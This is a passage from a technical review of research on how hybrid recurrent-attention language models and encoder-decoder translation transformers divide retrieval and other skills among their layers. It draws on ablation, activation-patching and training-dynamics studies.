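The limit is less strict than it sounds. Jelassi and colleagues point out that a state of 1,000 numbers with 32 bits each has room for about 2,000 tokens, although a model may not learn to use that room. To measure how much of it training can use, Lindqvist and Orvieto trained small models to remember random key-value pairs. They found that a model with a state of S numbers retrieves about S/32 pairs. Even at 16 bits per number, that is 512 bits of state for each pair, which takes at most 24 bits to write down. But language models have large states. A single layer of the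 size used in a 340-million-parameter model learned to retrieve 3,442 of 4,096 pairs. Recurrence can therefore easily handle a short list of items, which matters for interpreting the tests below.

### Removing attention

In *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, Michalak and Abreu (2025) hid a piece of information in up to 4,096 tokens of irrelevant text and asked the hybrid models RecurrentGemma-2B, RecurrentGemma-9B and Jamba-Mini-1.6 about it. With all attention heads turned off during the answer, all three models scored zero. Repeating the text and the question, a technique meant to help recurrent models, did not restore retrieval. Jamba still retrieved almost perfectly with only 5 of the 32 heads left on in each attention layer. In that setup, it scored six points below the intact model on MMLU, compared with about 42 points below with no attention.

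The RecurrentGemma-2B experiments also separated reading the text from answering. The intact model found the hidden item 50.3% of the time. Accuracy fell to 3.7% when attention to the item was blocked during the answer. When attention was turned off during reading and restored for the answer, accuracy rose from the intact model's 50.3% to 68.8%. In this model, then, the lookup requires attention during the answer but not during reading.

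Bick, Xing and Gu (2025), in *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, found that MMLU depends on retrieval as well as knowledge, because a model that knows the answer must still find the letter that goes with it. In the hybrid Zamba2-7B, they picked nine attention heads that were especially important for MMLU and stopped them from reading earlier positions at the moment of answering. MMLU accuracy fell from 64.3% to 34.9%, where guessing would score 25%. The average on tests that score the full text of each answer stayed at 70%. This stable average is more informative than the MMLU drop, because they chose the heads for their effect on MMLU.

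Bick and colleagues also found that recurrent layers can do this job, but less well. Purely recurrent models, like transformers, develop one unit that condenses each answer option into its last token and a later unit that picks out the right option, but their selection is blurrier and takes more units. To measure the effect, the researchers built a recurrent copy of Llama-3.1-8B by training each layer to imitate the original. The copy scored 64% on the knowledge tests, close to the original's 69%, but 33% on MMLU, compared with 67%. Restoring the original layer 17 raised the MMLU score to 50%, while restoring most other layers made little difference or lowered it.

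*Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* (Bick, Xing and Gu, 2026) converted a transformer with 512 attention heads into a mostly recurrent model. The model answered 13.2% of dictionary lookups correctly with no attention heads and 99.0% with the ten most important ones. Its scores on knowledge tests were about the same either way.

Removing recurrence does broader damage than removing attention. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures*, tested Falcon-H1-0.5B, in which every block contains attention and recurrent paths side by side. Perplexity rose 53-fold without the recurrent paths and 3.2-fold without attention. In Qwen3.5-0.8B, it rose about 35,200-fold without the recurrent layers and about 82-fold without attention, but that model has 18 recurrent layers and only 6 attention layers, and removing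 18 random layers was even worse. MMLU fell to about chance in both models whichever kind they removed, so removing whole groups of layers is too crude to show where each skill is located.

### Keeping one memory or mixing two

*What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) erased the models' memories instead of removing layers. After a hybrid had processed a context, such as a dictionary or an instruction to answer only in French, the researchers deleted either the KV cache or the recurrent state. They then asked a question, which every layer processed as usual. The table shows results, in percent, for a typical model and for the one that fits the pattern least.

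| Model | Task | Both memories | Attention's only | Recurrence's only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | Look up a dictionary entry | 100 | 89 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Name the item at a position in a list | 100 | 98 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Answer in the requested language | 97 | 1 | 70 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Keep up a persona, such as a pirate | 69 | 14 | 49 |
| Falcon-H1-34B | Look up a dictionary entry | 100 | 85 | 0 |
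| Falcon-H1-34B | Name the item at a position in a list | 100 | 96 | 2 |
| Falcon-H1-34B | Answer in the requested language | 96 | 25 | 41 |
| Falcon-H1-34B | Keep up a persona, such as a pirate | 80 | 33 | 18 |

Afendulev and colleagues tested nine hybrids, and recurrence alone scored zero on dictionary lookup in all of them. A software fault could produce the same result, because many implementations silently ignore a restored recurrent state when they next process several tokens at once. The researchers found and fixed this fault in one model, and checked that the state influenced the output in every model.

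Erasing one of a model's memories creates a condition that never occurred in training, so the researchers also combined the KV cache from one context with the recurrent state from another. The two contexts had different dictionaries and asked for answers in different languages. Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B always gave the value from the first context in the language requested by the second. Falcon-H1-34B also always gave the value from the first context, but used the second context's language only about 72% of the time.

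The KV cache contains the language instruction. With only that memory, Qwen3.5-9B could name the requested language in 90% of cases, but it almost never answered in that language. The recurrent state seems to hold the gist of the context. With only its recurrent state, Qwen3.5-4B was asked which words had been on a list. It wrongly accepted related words 87% of the time, such as "sleep" after a list with "bed", "pillow" and "dream", and accepted unrelated words 10% of the time. With only the KV cache, it never accepted related words that had not been on the list.

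The division is less sharp in ordinary question answering. *Balancing Memory Pathways* (Lee, Singh and colleagues, 2026) found that Qwen3.5-4B was 30.2% accurate with both memories, 20.2% with only attention's and 5.1% with only recurrence's. Attention's memory preserved 63% of the accuracy on answers that appear word for word in the text, but only 46% on other answers.

### Recurrent layers prepare the lookup

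In several hybrid models, recurrent layers supply most of the query that attention uses to look things up. In *Who Asks, Who Answers*, Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026) studied Qwen3.5-9B, which has blocks of three recurrent layers separated by single attention layers. They ran it on pairs of prompts that contained the same eight-entry dictionary but asked about different entries, then copied one block's output at the last token from the first run into the second. Copying the output of the block just before the attention layer that does the lookup made the model answer the first prompt's question in 99% of pairs, while copying any other block's output had no effect.

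To find out what the block contributes, they recomputed the attention with either the query or the keys from a run without the block. Attention favored the correct entry in only about half of the prompts with the altered query, but in all of them with the altered keys.

Removing this block left Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy at 100%, because later attention layers compensated, but reduced the smaller Qwen3.5-0.8B's accuracy to 13%. Removing the first recurrent layer reduced accuracy to 5% or less in every model. The loss of that layer's memory can't explain this drop, because in Qwen3.5-9B a linear map that treats each token separately could replace the whole first block without any loss of retrieval. The rest of the network evidently needs the tokens in a certain form.

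Granite4.0-1B and Qwen3.5-0.8B, two hybrids from different developers, divide the lookup so similarly that a block from one worked in the other, even though their recurrent layers are of different types. Granite scored 1% without its query-building block and 92% with Qwen's corresponding block, connected by linear maps. With a linear map alone, it scored 24%.

*The Key Handoff* extends this to two-step questions. If the ball belongs to Alice and Alice is in the garden, a model must work out "Alice" before it can find the ball. The researchers copied the last token's hidden state from one story to another at different depths in the model, to see where it switched from pointing to Alice to pointing to a place. In the hybrid Nemotron-H, attention layers accounted for 95% of this change, although they make up only 4 of the 28 layers that combine information across tokens. Recurrent layers carried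 the name to those attention layers. In another hybrid, one attention layer used up the name, and a recurrent layer then restored it for a later attention layer.

Recurrent layers also prepare the keys that attention searches. When a text contains "Anna Oslo" and later repeats "Anna", attention has to find "Oslo" by the word before it. In *The Token Before the Value Is the Key*, Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2026) disrupted the layers that write "Anna" into the key for "Oslo", then restored only that key inside the attention layer. In Qwen3.5-4B, this recovered 98% of the drop caused by the disruption.

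These findings are consistent with the memory-erasing tests. When those tests left only the KV cache, the recurrent layers had already helped write its keys and could still build a query from the question. Retrieval in these models therefore takes several steps, and the prediction holds for the step that matches the query to an item and copies it.

### Retrieval after the last attention layer

Even that step has exceptions. *The Key Handoff* examines hybrids in which two to eight recurrent layers follow the last attention layer. It replaced these layers' memories with ones from a story in which Alice and Bob had swapped places. In four of seven hybrids, the answer moved toward Alice's new place. The odds of the new place against the old one rose by a factor of 2.7 in Nemotron-H and by less in the other three. With the last attention layer intact, this did not change the top answer, because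 attention had already put the original place well ahead. When the paper skipped that layer's contribution, the new place became the top answer in 22 percentage points more of the stories in Nemotron-H, but in only 1.4 points more in the weakest of the four.

Architecture doesn't determine which hybrids retrieve information through their recurrent layers. Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 did, but the larger model it was compressed from did not. Nemotron-H did so for place names but not for numbers. Recurrent retrieval therefore occurs, but inconsistently, and it is usually too weak to determine the answer.

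### Feasibility, cost or learning speed?

The counting argument explains why retrieval from a very long text has to use attention, but it can't explain why Qwen3.5-4B's recurrent state failed on lists of 4 to 10 items. A single recurrent layer can learn to recall thousands of pairs, so something other than capacity determined which kind of layer did the retrieval on these short lists.

Saving computation can't explain why retrieval ends up in attention, since attention takes more computation than recurrence on long texts. Training might favor attention because retrieval needs a smaller weight norm there, but none of these studies measured how much norm retrieval needs in each kind of layer.

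Retrieval errors raise the loss, and attention makes fewer of them than recurrence does. Lindqvist and Orvieto trained one attention model and four recurrent ones on the same text. Their losses on ordinary tokens differed by at most 0.04 nats. But when a rare token reappeared after the same preceding token, at least 512 tokens later, the recurrent models' losses were 0.52 to 0.85 nats higher than the attention model's. So even where recurrence can retrieve, using attention instead can lower the loss, particularly over long distances.

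Attention can also learn retrieval faster. In Jelassi and colleagues' experiments, transformers learned to copy strings of up to 300 letters from about a hundredth as many examples as the best recurrent model needed. Ordinary text gives recurrent layers little practice at retrieval, since only 1.7% of the tokens in Lindqvist and Orvieto's sample completed a rare word pair that had appeared earlier in the text. After ordinary training, their recurrent model correctly predicted 56% of the tokens when a 2,048-token passage was repeated, compared with 95.4% for the attention model. After extra training on copying, the recurrent model reached 99.8% on passages twice as long.

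These comparisons are between separate models. Within a single hybrid, recurrence can learn retrieval first, as it did in Shen and colleagues' small hybrids. Training also affects the division, and it partly explains why the recurrent state played a small role in Qwen3.5-4B's answers. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the model's accuracy from 20.2% to 25.0% when it could use only attention's memory, but accuracy stayed at about 5% when it could use only recurrence's memory. When Lee and colleagues added a loss term that blocked attention's access to the earlier text, the model used its recurrent state more, and its overall accuracy rose by 3.9 points more than with ordinary fine-tuning.

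The prediction about retrieval was correct, but mostly for reasons other than resource use. For long texts, the reason was feasibility. For short texts, the reasons were accuracy and probably learning speed.

### Did anyone predict language and persona?

Language and persona are a better test of the efficiency argument, because both kinds of layer can support them. Transformers without recurrence play characters and follow instructions about language. In the hybrids, the KV cache held the instruction in a form the model could report, but the recurrent state usually controlled whether the model followed it.

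None of these studies cites anyone who predicted this. Afendulev and colleagues found a different "natural first guess" misleading, namely that attention serves as long-term memory and the recurrent state as a short-term buffer. According to Shen and colleagues, designers also expect the work to be divided by distance. On that view, recalling an instruction from the start of a long conversation should depend on attention, because the instruction is far away.

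After the fact, one could use efficiency to argue for either recurrence or attention. The choice of language affects every word of the answer, so keeping it in the recurrent state, which every step uses anyway, may be more efficient than looking it up each time. One could equally argue that attention needs only a single stored instruction, which it can find exactly. Neither argument explains why persona depended on recurrence in Falcon-H1-3B, slightly more on attention in Falcon-H1-7B, and clearly more on attention in Falcon-H1-34B.

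## What happens when the less suitable component learns first?

Tests on released hybrids show which layers retrieve at the end of training, but not how they came to do so. Shen and colleagues tracked how retrieval developed during training, using a task small enough to repeat many times, and then tried to change the outcome in language models.

### Five digits and a long gap

In their task, a model reads a marker, five random digits, a long row of spaces and another marker, then must repeat the digits. The gap is either 64 or 8,192 spaces, in equal proportions unless stated otherwise. The loss counts only the five answer digits. The model has 3.6 million parameters and four layers, which alternate between recurrence and attention. The recurrent layers use Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), which combines the delta rule with gates that let old contents fade. Large hybrids such as Kimi K3 also use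 KDA.

To find out which layers supply a digit, Shen and colleagues used a form of activation patching. They took two inputs that differed in a single digit, a in one and b in the other, and defined the margin as the model's score for a minus its score for b. While the model processed the input with a, they replaced one layer's output just before the answer with its output on the input with b. The layer's retrieval score is

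margin before the swap − margin after the swap

If the margin falls from 8 to 1, the layer scores 7. The inputs are otherwise identical, so the swap can change only the information the layer has read about that digit. A layer that only prepares a query for a later lookup scores zero, so the measure captures only the step that delivers the digit.

After 1,500 updates, the recurrent layers did most of the retrieval, even over the gap of 8,192 spaces. Five digits are only about 17 bits, which a recurrent state can easily hold. Recurrence is therefore not the less suitable component for this task, though it is for retrieval in long texts with many items.

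### Freezing the recurrent layers

Shen and colleagues then stopped updating the recurrent blocks at one of 24 points between the start of training and update 600. The frozen blocks still processed the input and passed gradients to earlier layers. Each time, attention's retrieval score rose sharply soon after the freeze. As in the two-pathway networks, the component that learned first had been removing the error that the other would have learned from. They call this competing learning.

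In a second experiment, Shen and colleagues let the recurrent blocks learn again after update 500. If the freeze had begun before about update 125, attention's score rose further and ended higher than in runs where recurrence stayed frozen. If the freeze had begun later, attention's score fell below its level in those runs. They conclude that attention kept the skill only when it had built up a large enough lead. But every freeze ended at the same update, so earlier freezes were also longer. A freeze from update 100 gave attention 400 updates without competition, and one from update 200 gave it 300. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of how much recurrence had already learned from the effect of how long attention had to catch up.

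They also measured the gradients on the attention layers, using ten random seeds. After recurrence was frozen at update 175, these gradients climbed to about ten times those of an unfrozen run at the same step. The increase was much smaller when recurrence resumed learning 50 updates later. The climb was gradual, as expected if the layers compete to reduce a shared error. Both runs have the same error at the moment of the freeze, and after that recurrence keeps reducing it only in the unfrozen run. Some of the tenfold ratio may therefore come from shrinking gradients in the unfrozen run.

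### Short and long gaps

The data also affected which component dominated. Shen and colleagues varied the share of short-gap examples from 0 to 100% in ten-point steps. Attention contributed more as long gaps became more common, but recurrence tended to dominate unless a large majority of examples had long gaps.

They attribute this to the forget gates, which start at low values. If the gates keep 95% of the state at each token, for example, about 4% of a digit's trace remains after 64 tokens and practically nothing after 8,192. At the start of training, a recurrent layer can therefore learn something from short gaps but almost nothing from long ones. Attention can read a distant token as directly as a near one, so it doesn't have this problem.

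This result makes it risky to predict localization from the architecture alone. The same two kinds of layer, with the same computational demands and starting values, divided the work differently when only the mix of examples changed. Natural language has more short-distance than long-distance patterns, so Shen and colleagues expected ordinary pretraining to favor recurrence.

### A head start for attention in language models

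To counteract this, they pretrained language models in two stages. For roughly the first eleventh of the training text, they froze the recurrent blocks at their random starting values and trained the attention blocks, word embeddings and final normalization, and then they trained everything. The models had three KDA layers for each attention layer and trained on texts of 16,384 tokens. They trained all layers of the comparison models from the start, on the same amount of the same text and with the same optimizer settings.

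The table shows results for standard training, then for staged training. Recall is the average score on six tests of finding information in a text, and RULER is a set of synthetic long-text tests. Both are scored in percent. LongPPL is perplexity on only the tokens that another model predicts much better when it has access to distant text, and lower values are better.

| Parameters | Training loss | Recall | RULER | LongPPL |
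|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 million | 3.590 → 3.570 | 10.4 → 14.1 | 2.8 → 8.8 | 258 → 109 |
| 250 million | 3.284 → 3.264 | 21.5 → 25.3 | 17.3 → 21.0 | 57.2 → 18.0 |
| 390 million | 3.161 → 3.144 | 26.7 → 31.3 | 22.3 → 26.9 | 17.1 → 11.2 |
| 510 million | 3.055 → 3.046 | 30.5 → 34.7 | 25.3 → 29.4 | 14.6 → 9.2 |
| 750 million | 2.977 → 2.971 | 33.5 → 37.5 | 26.5 → 32.8 | 12.7 → 8.1 |
| 1 billion | 2.874 → 2.868 | 36.5 → 38.1 | 32.8 → 36.0 | 7.7 → 6.5 |

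Staged training improved retrieval at every size, although each model was trained with only one random seed. It also raised recall in two hybrids of about 400 million parameters that used other recurrent layers, from 17.3% to 32.1% with Gated DeltaNet and from 24.6% to 30.1% with gated linear attention.

The improvement in training loss shrank from 0.020 in the smallest model to 0.006 in the largest. Shen and colleagues fitted curves to these losses and suggest that the advantage continues well beyond the sizes they tested. But their formulas predict that it falls from about 0.007 at a billion parameters (not counting embeddings) to about 0.002 at ten billion. The typical error of the fits is about 0.013, which is larger than either predicted advantage, so the fits are weak evidence about large models.

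Shen and colleagues also tested where retrieval ended up in the 510-million-parameter models, each of which has 12 groups of attention heads. They ranked the groups by how much they relied on distant text, then restricted them one after another to the first 128 and latest 256 tokens, starting with those that relied on it least. Accuracy in finding hidden passwords dropped sharply only when they reached the last three groups in the staged model and the last group in the standard model. Staged training thus produced more attention heads for retrieval, but the standard model also needed attention, so recurrence had not taken over retrieval in ordinary text to the extent that it had in the digit task.

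### Large windows delay retrieval

Attention over a local window, like recurrence, can learn sooner than full attention. Many hybrids combine local and full attention, and the local layers retrieve just as precisely when the item is inside the window. In *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures*, Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared windows of 128, 512 and 2,048 tokens, along with three kinds of recurrent layer. All their main hybrids alternated these layers with full attention, one to one.

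The models had 15 to 104 million parameters (not counting embeddings) and were trained on 100 to 1,000 tokens per parameter. The designs hardly differed in ordinary loss, but after short training they differed in LongPPL, and the model with the largest window was clearly the worst. With more training, the hybrids approached a similar LongPPL, close to that of a model with full attention in every layer.

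One of their control experiments shows how an early difference can vanish. Recurrent layers often include a short convolution, which mixes each token with its immediate neighbors. Qiao and colleagues trained their smallest Gated DeltaNet hybrid with and without it:

| Training tokens per parameter | LongPPL with convolution | LongPPL without |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80.8 | 91.4 |
| 200 | 19.2 | 25.0 |
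| 500 | 12.9 | 12.3 |
| 1,000 | 11.4 | 11.0 |

At 200 tokens per parameter, the model with the convolution was better at long-range retrieval, but at 500 the model without it was slightly ahead.

Qiao and colleagues argue that the large-window model starts slowly because its local layers leave less for full attention to learn. Suppose the next word is a name that last appeared 1,000 tokens earlier. With a window of 128 tokens, the local layers before the first full-attention layer can hardly reach the name, so full attention has to learn to find it. With a window of 2,048, a local layer can copy the name, so full attention gets much less training in finding it.

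To observe the delay directly, they trained window hybrids for 4,000 steps, picked the full-attention head best at retrieval at the end, and looked back at its gradients. With the 2,048-token window, this head began to learn effectively only around step 1,500. Other heads in the same model showed no such delay, so the large window was not slowing training as a whole. Cheng and colleagues, who studied how hybrids build the keys for retrieval, saw a similar effect among much smaller windows of 2 to 16 tokens. The mechanism that writes the preceding word into a key developed earliest with the narrowest window.

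### Measuring the signal by distance

How large a window has to be to cause this delay depends on how far back the useful information in ordinary text usually is. Qiao and colleagues estimated this with Llama-3.1-8B, a trained language model that uses full attention:

1. Run the model on a long document and add up its output scores near the end of the text. Call the sum s.
2. For the token d positions before the end, calculate the gradient of s with respect to that token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it at the input.
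3. Take the length of this gradient and average it over many documents. The result, G(d), shows how strongly a small change to a token at distance d affects the scores.

G(d) was substantial between 512 and 2,048 tokens, then fell to a flat baseline. A window of 2,048 tokens therefore covers most of the range in which earlier tokens noticeably affect the output, while a window of 128 leaves much of that range to full attention. The researchers used a model trained on other text because they assume that these distances depend mainly on language.

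However, this measure is flawed because the sum s includes the scores of every word in the vocabulary. If a distant token raises the score of "Paris" by 1 and lowers that of "Rome" by 1, s stays the same even though the prediction changes. Raising every score by 1 changes s without affecting the prediction, and Qiao and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that such a common shift carries no training signal of its own. G(d) is thus only a rough guide to how much a distant token helps prediction. There must also be some useful signal beyond 2,048 tokens, because full attention eventually learned long-range retrieval in the large-window model. The delayed gradients in the retrieval head are better evidence for the explanation.

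A separate group, Cabannes, Beck and colleagues (2025), found the same effect in larger models. In *Short window attention enables long-term memorization*, they combined window attention with recurrent layers and used no full attention, so only recurrence could carry information directly over long distances. They trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on 150 billion tokens. On tests of retrieving items from long texts, the hybrid with a 128-token window scored 16 points higher than the one with a 2,048-token window. The large-window hybrid did about as well as a model with only window attention, which suggests that its recurrent layers contributed little to retrieval.

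Cabannes and colleagues then switched the window at random between 128 and 2,048 tokens during most of training. In models with 7 billion parameters, this raised the average retrieval score from 29.5% to 37.9%, even though they tested both models with the large window. The large window evidently hurt retrieval by leaving recurrence too little to learn from during training. Here attention learned first and recurrence fell behind, the reverse of what happened in the digit task.

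### Does recurrence carry long-range retrieval?

The Shen and Qiao papers, which share five authors, both report that one kind of layer can slow down learning in another, but their results on recurrence differ. In the digit task, recurrence took over retrieval. In the language hybrids that Qiao and colleagues trained, recurrence carried little long-range information, and full attention developed retrieval heads faster alongside it than alongside a large window.

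Two tests support the Qiao result. When the researchers limited full attention to about 2,048 tokens, LongPPL rose sharply in every hybrid, but it hardly changed when they limited recurrence to about the same distance. This shows that predictions depended on full attention's access to distant text. The researchers also hid one of eight numbers in a text of 16,000 tokens and trained a probe on each layer to find where the number became readable. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The probe's accuracy jumped at one full-attention layer in each hybrid, from 15% to 62% with Mamba-2 layers and from 27% to 74% with Gated DeltaNet layers.

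| | Digit task | Staged pretraining | Recurrent hybrids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Shen and colleagues | Shen and colleagues | Qiao and colleagues |
| Total parameters | 3.6 million | 180 million to 1 billion | 71 to 217 million |
| Recurrent layers per attention layer | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Training | 48,000 short exercises | About 22 tokens per parameter | 100 to 1,000 tokens per parameter |
| Long-range retrieval after standard training | Mostly recurrence | Needs attention, but few heads | Mostly attention |

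The task probably explains much of the difference. In the digit task, every answer that counts toward the loss requires retrieval, and recurrence can solve the task almost perfectly. In ordinary text, retrieval lowers the loss only occasionally, and the recurrent models that Lindqvist and Orvieto trained needed extra training to retrieve well.

The strength of the recurrent layers may matter too. Qiao and colleagues removed the short convolution and shrank the layers to keep the number of parameters equal across designs. Each head of their Gated DeltaNet layers has a state of 46 × 46, or 2,116 numbers, while a KDA head in the Shen models has a state of 128 × 256, or 32,768 numbers.

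Cheng and colleagues tested the effect of a stronger state in a small model with one recurrent layer followed by attention. They varied how much of its state the recurrent layer kept at each token and how strongly it read from that state. At the weakest setting, recall was 93% accurate and went through attention. Disrupting the key that the recurrent layer prepared for attention lowered the margin for the right answer by 7.07, while disrupting what the layer read from its own state had no effect. At the strongest setting, recall was 98% accurate, but disrupting the key had no effect and disrupting the state reading lowered the margin by 24.67. Retrieval had moved from attention to the recurrent layer, a shift that would have been hard to detect from accuracy alone.

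Training length is a more likely explanation than model size, since the language models in the two papers overlap in size. The staged models were trained on far less text per parameter than even the shortest runs in the Qiao study, where the differences between designs were largest. Staged training may therefore help partly by reaching sooner a result that standard training would also reach. Released hybrids are consistent with this, since they usually train for much longer and rely on attention for most of their exact retrieval.

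### Predicting the end of training and its course

The component that learns a skill first should keep it only if it leaves no errors for another component to correct. In the digit task, recurrence can answer everything correctly, so no errors remain to train attention. A window of 2,048 tokens can't reach an item 5,000 tokens back, and a recurrent state loses detail in a long text, so both leave some retrieval errors that continue to train full attention, however slowly. This would explain why recurrence kept the skill in the digit task, while the first learner in the other case only delayed full attention. The explanation is inferred from comparing the two papers, and neither tested it directly.

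If this is right, predicting where a skill ends up after a long training run requires knowing which component makes fewer errors on it once both have had time to learn. This resembles the usual efficiency argument, with accuracy in place of computation. Predicting the course of training requires knowing how far back useful information lies in the data, how wide the windows are, and how quickly the recurrent state fades at the start. These factors also determine the final division if training stops before the slower component has caught up. None of the results gives a rule for how much training is enough. In the Qiao study it took several hundred tokens per parameter, and the window effect in the 1.4-billion-parameter models was still large after about 107 tokens per parameter.

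Nobody has run these comparisons at frontier scale. The staged models have at most a billion parameters, while the largest hybrids have trillions. Qiao and colleagues trained on at most about 100 billion tokens and did not include KDA, the layer that took over retrieval in the digit task. They also used long texts from the start, whereas developers usually pretrain on shorter texts and extend the length later. If the digit results carry over, starting with shorter texts should favor recurrence, because the long gaps that help attention are missing when the layers begin to specialize.

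A decisive experiment would train a large KDA hybrid with and without the early freeze, on several hundred tokens per parameter, and measure retrieval throughout training. If both versions end up equally good at retrieval, the freeze only saves time. Otherwise, the order in which the layers learned has permanently changed what the model can do.

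## How do an encoder and a decoder divide the work?

An encoder and a decoder have different inputs and different jobs. In translation, the best-studied case, the encoder reads the source sentence once and turns each word into a list of numbers. The decoder writes the translation word by word, using the words it has already written and, through a mechanism called cross-attention, the encoder's output. The encoder can process all its words in parallel, while the decoder has to run once for every output word. If training put skills where they run fastest, as much of the work as possible should end up in the encoder.

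### Deep encoders and shallow decoders

Early translation transformers usually had as many layers in the encoder as in the decoder. He, Tan and Qin (2019), in *Hard but Robust, Easy but Sensitive*, tested whether the two needed equal depth. They trained small models on 153,000 German-English or 182,000 Romanian-English sentence pairs. Starting from two layers in each, they found that adding encoder layers improved translation more than adding decoder layers did. When they fixed the total at 12 layers, models with a shallow encoder typically did worse than models with a shallow decoder.

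He and colleagues also retrained one half from scratch while keeping the other, already trained half fixed. The decoder learned faster, and they concluded that it has the easier task. One reason is that the preceding words reveal much about the next one. Accuracy fell most when they hid the word just before the one to be predicted, and less when they hid a distant word. The retraining test doesn't show which half would learn a shared skill first, though, because each half was retrained with a partner that was already trained.

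Xu, van Genabith and colleagues (2020), in *Probing Word Translations in the Transformer and Trading Decoder for Encoder Layers*, asked at which layer a Transformer translates a word. They froze an English-German model and trained a linear map from each layer to the model's output layer. Then they measured how often the result was the correct German word.

| Layer | Encoder (% correct) | Decoder (% correct) |
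|---|---|---|
| Word embeddings | 40.7 | 13.7 |
| 1 | 41.9 | 20.5 |
| 2 | 43.8 | 26.1 |
| 3 | 45.5 | 34.1 |
| 4 | 47.1 | 55.0 |
| 5 | 48.4 | 66.1 |
| 6 | 49.2 | 70.8 |

Translation seems to begin before the first encoder layer, but the two columns are not directly comparable. The researchers used the trained decoder's attention patterns to align English positions with German words, so the encoder's probe receives information about which English word matters for each German one. The decoder has to compute this itself. With an untrained encoder and the same attention patterns, the probe was still right 23.7% of the time. Training therefore accounts for about 17 points at the embeddings and another 8.5 across the six layers.

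Xu and colleagues also converted the last encoder layer directly into German words, in English order. They scored the result with BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100. When only single words were counted, the encoder's output scored 48.6 and the full model's 62.0. On ordinary BLEU, which also counts phrases, the scores were 13.5 and 33.3. The encoder's output thus contains many of the right words, but in the wrong order.

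If the encoder already translates, the decoder may need fewer layers. The table shows what happened when Xu and colleagues moved layers from the decoder to the encoder, and when they made the encoder even deeper.

| Encoder layers | Decoder layers | BLEU | Seconds to translate the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 27.96 | 44 |
| 8 | 4 | 28.61 | 31 |
| 10 | 2 | 28.47 | 19 |
| 11 | 1 | 27.02 | 13 |
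| 18 | 4 | 29.38 | 32 |

With ten encoder layers and two decoder layers, the model was slightly better than the balanced one, 2.3 times as fast, and smaller, because decoder layers also contain cross-attention. But the probes do not suggest that much of the work moved into the encoder. The last encoder layer gave the right word 50.4% of the time, only about one point more than in the balanced model. The decoder apparently did nearly the same job with fewer layers, since its accuracy rose from 14.0% to 68.8% in two layers, almost as far as the larger decoder's had in six.

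In *Deep Encoder, Shallow Decoder*, Kasai, Pappas and colleagues (2020) cut the decoder to one layer and deepened the encoder to 12. On English-German, this model matched the balanced one at 28.3 BLEU and translated single sentences more than 2.5 times as fast. The two also tied on English-French at 42.0, but the model with one decoder layer scored 0.8 points lower on English-Romanian. All these models were trained on another model's translations. With human translations, the model with one decoder layer scored 26.9 on English-German, compared with 27.4 for the balanced model. One decoder layer is therefore nearly enough, particularly when the training data is easy to imitate, as another model's translations are.

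### Savings that training never sees

Kasai and colleagues also analyzed where the time goes. Let the source and the translation each have N words, and let the encoder have E layers and the decoder D. Leaving out constants, the total number of operations is proportional to

E·N² + D·N²

and the time, if the hardware can do everything in parallel that doesn't depend on an earlier result, to

E·N + D·N²

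For a sentence of 20 words, a model with six encoder layers and six decoder layers uses 4,800 units of computation and 2,520 units of time. A model with twelve encoder layers and one decoder layer uses slightly more computation (5,200 units) but much less time (640 units). Which model is more efficient therefore depends on whether efficiency means less computation or less time.

Neither quantity can have influenced training, because the loss measures only prediction error. The decoder also isn't slow during training, because it receives the correct earlier words from the training data and can process all positions at once. When Xu and colleagues went from six decoder layers to two, training time fell from 33.6 to 30.2 hours, while translation time fell by more than half.

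The researchers also set the number of layers in each model before training, then compared the results. Their experiments show where an extra layer reduces errors most, and engineers favor that placement because the resulting models are fast. The experiments don't show that gradient descent moves skills between the encoder and the decoder to save resources.

A better explanation is that an ordinary decoder has little work to do because it produces one word at a time and can use the words it has already produced. Kasai and colleagues compared ordinary decoders with ones that predict all the words in parallel and then revise them a few times, so they have no finished beginning of the sentence to use. Replacing six encoder and six decoder layers with 12 encoder layers and one decoder layer lowered BLEU from 27.4 to 26.8 for one of these parallel decoders and from 27.4 to 26.3 for another.

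Word order seems to be part of the reason. The researchers rearranged the English sentences to follow German word order and trained the models again. Ordinary models gained 4.3 points whether they had six decoder layers or one. The first parallel model gained 3.6 points with six decoder layers and 4.8 with one, which suggests that the deeper decoder had been doing some of the reordering. So reordering needed more layers in the parallel model than in the ordinary ones, although the task was the same.

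### Grammar on both sides

Some skills are present to a similar degree in both the encoder and the decoder. In *What do Neural Machine Translation Models Learn about Morphology?*, Belinkov, Durrani and colleagues (2017) trained probes on recurrent translation models to predict the part of speech of Arabic words. The probe was 89.6% accurate with an encoder that read Arabic and 86.7% accurate with a decoder that wrote it.

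The connection between the encoder and decoder affected what the encoder learned. Without attention, the decoder received only one summary of the sentence, and the probe's accuracy dropped to 74.1% on the encoder but only to 85.5% on the decoder. Translation quality also fell sharply, from 24.7 to 11.9 BLEU for Arabic to English. The encoder probably learned less because training errors no longer reached individual source words directly.

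The decoder's language also mattered. Encoders trained on the same Arabic sentences represented Arabic grammar best when the output was English, less well when it was German, and worst when it was Hebrew. This is surprising because English has the least word structure of the three. An encoder trained only to reproduce the Arabic text did so almost perfectly, but the probe performed worse on its representations. What an encoder learns therefore depends on what the decoder has to produce, so the encoder's design and input aren't enough to predict it.

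### Large language models as encoders

More recent work seems to reverse the older advice about depth. *Beyond Decoder-only* (Luo, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) used the 32-layer language model Llama3-8B as the encoder of a translation system. An adaptor, with up to a few extra encoder layers, passes the encoder's output to a small decoder. Adding layers to the adaptor helped only modestly, while a deeper decoder consistently improved translation, especially from English into other languages. Going from 8 to 16 decoder layers also made translation 39% slower.

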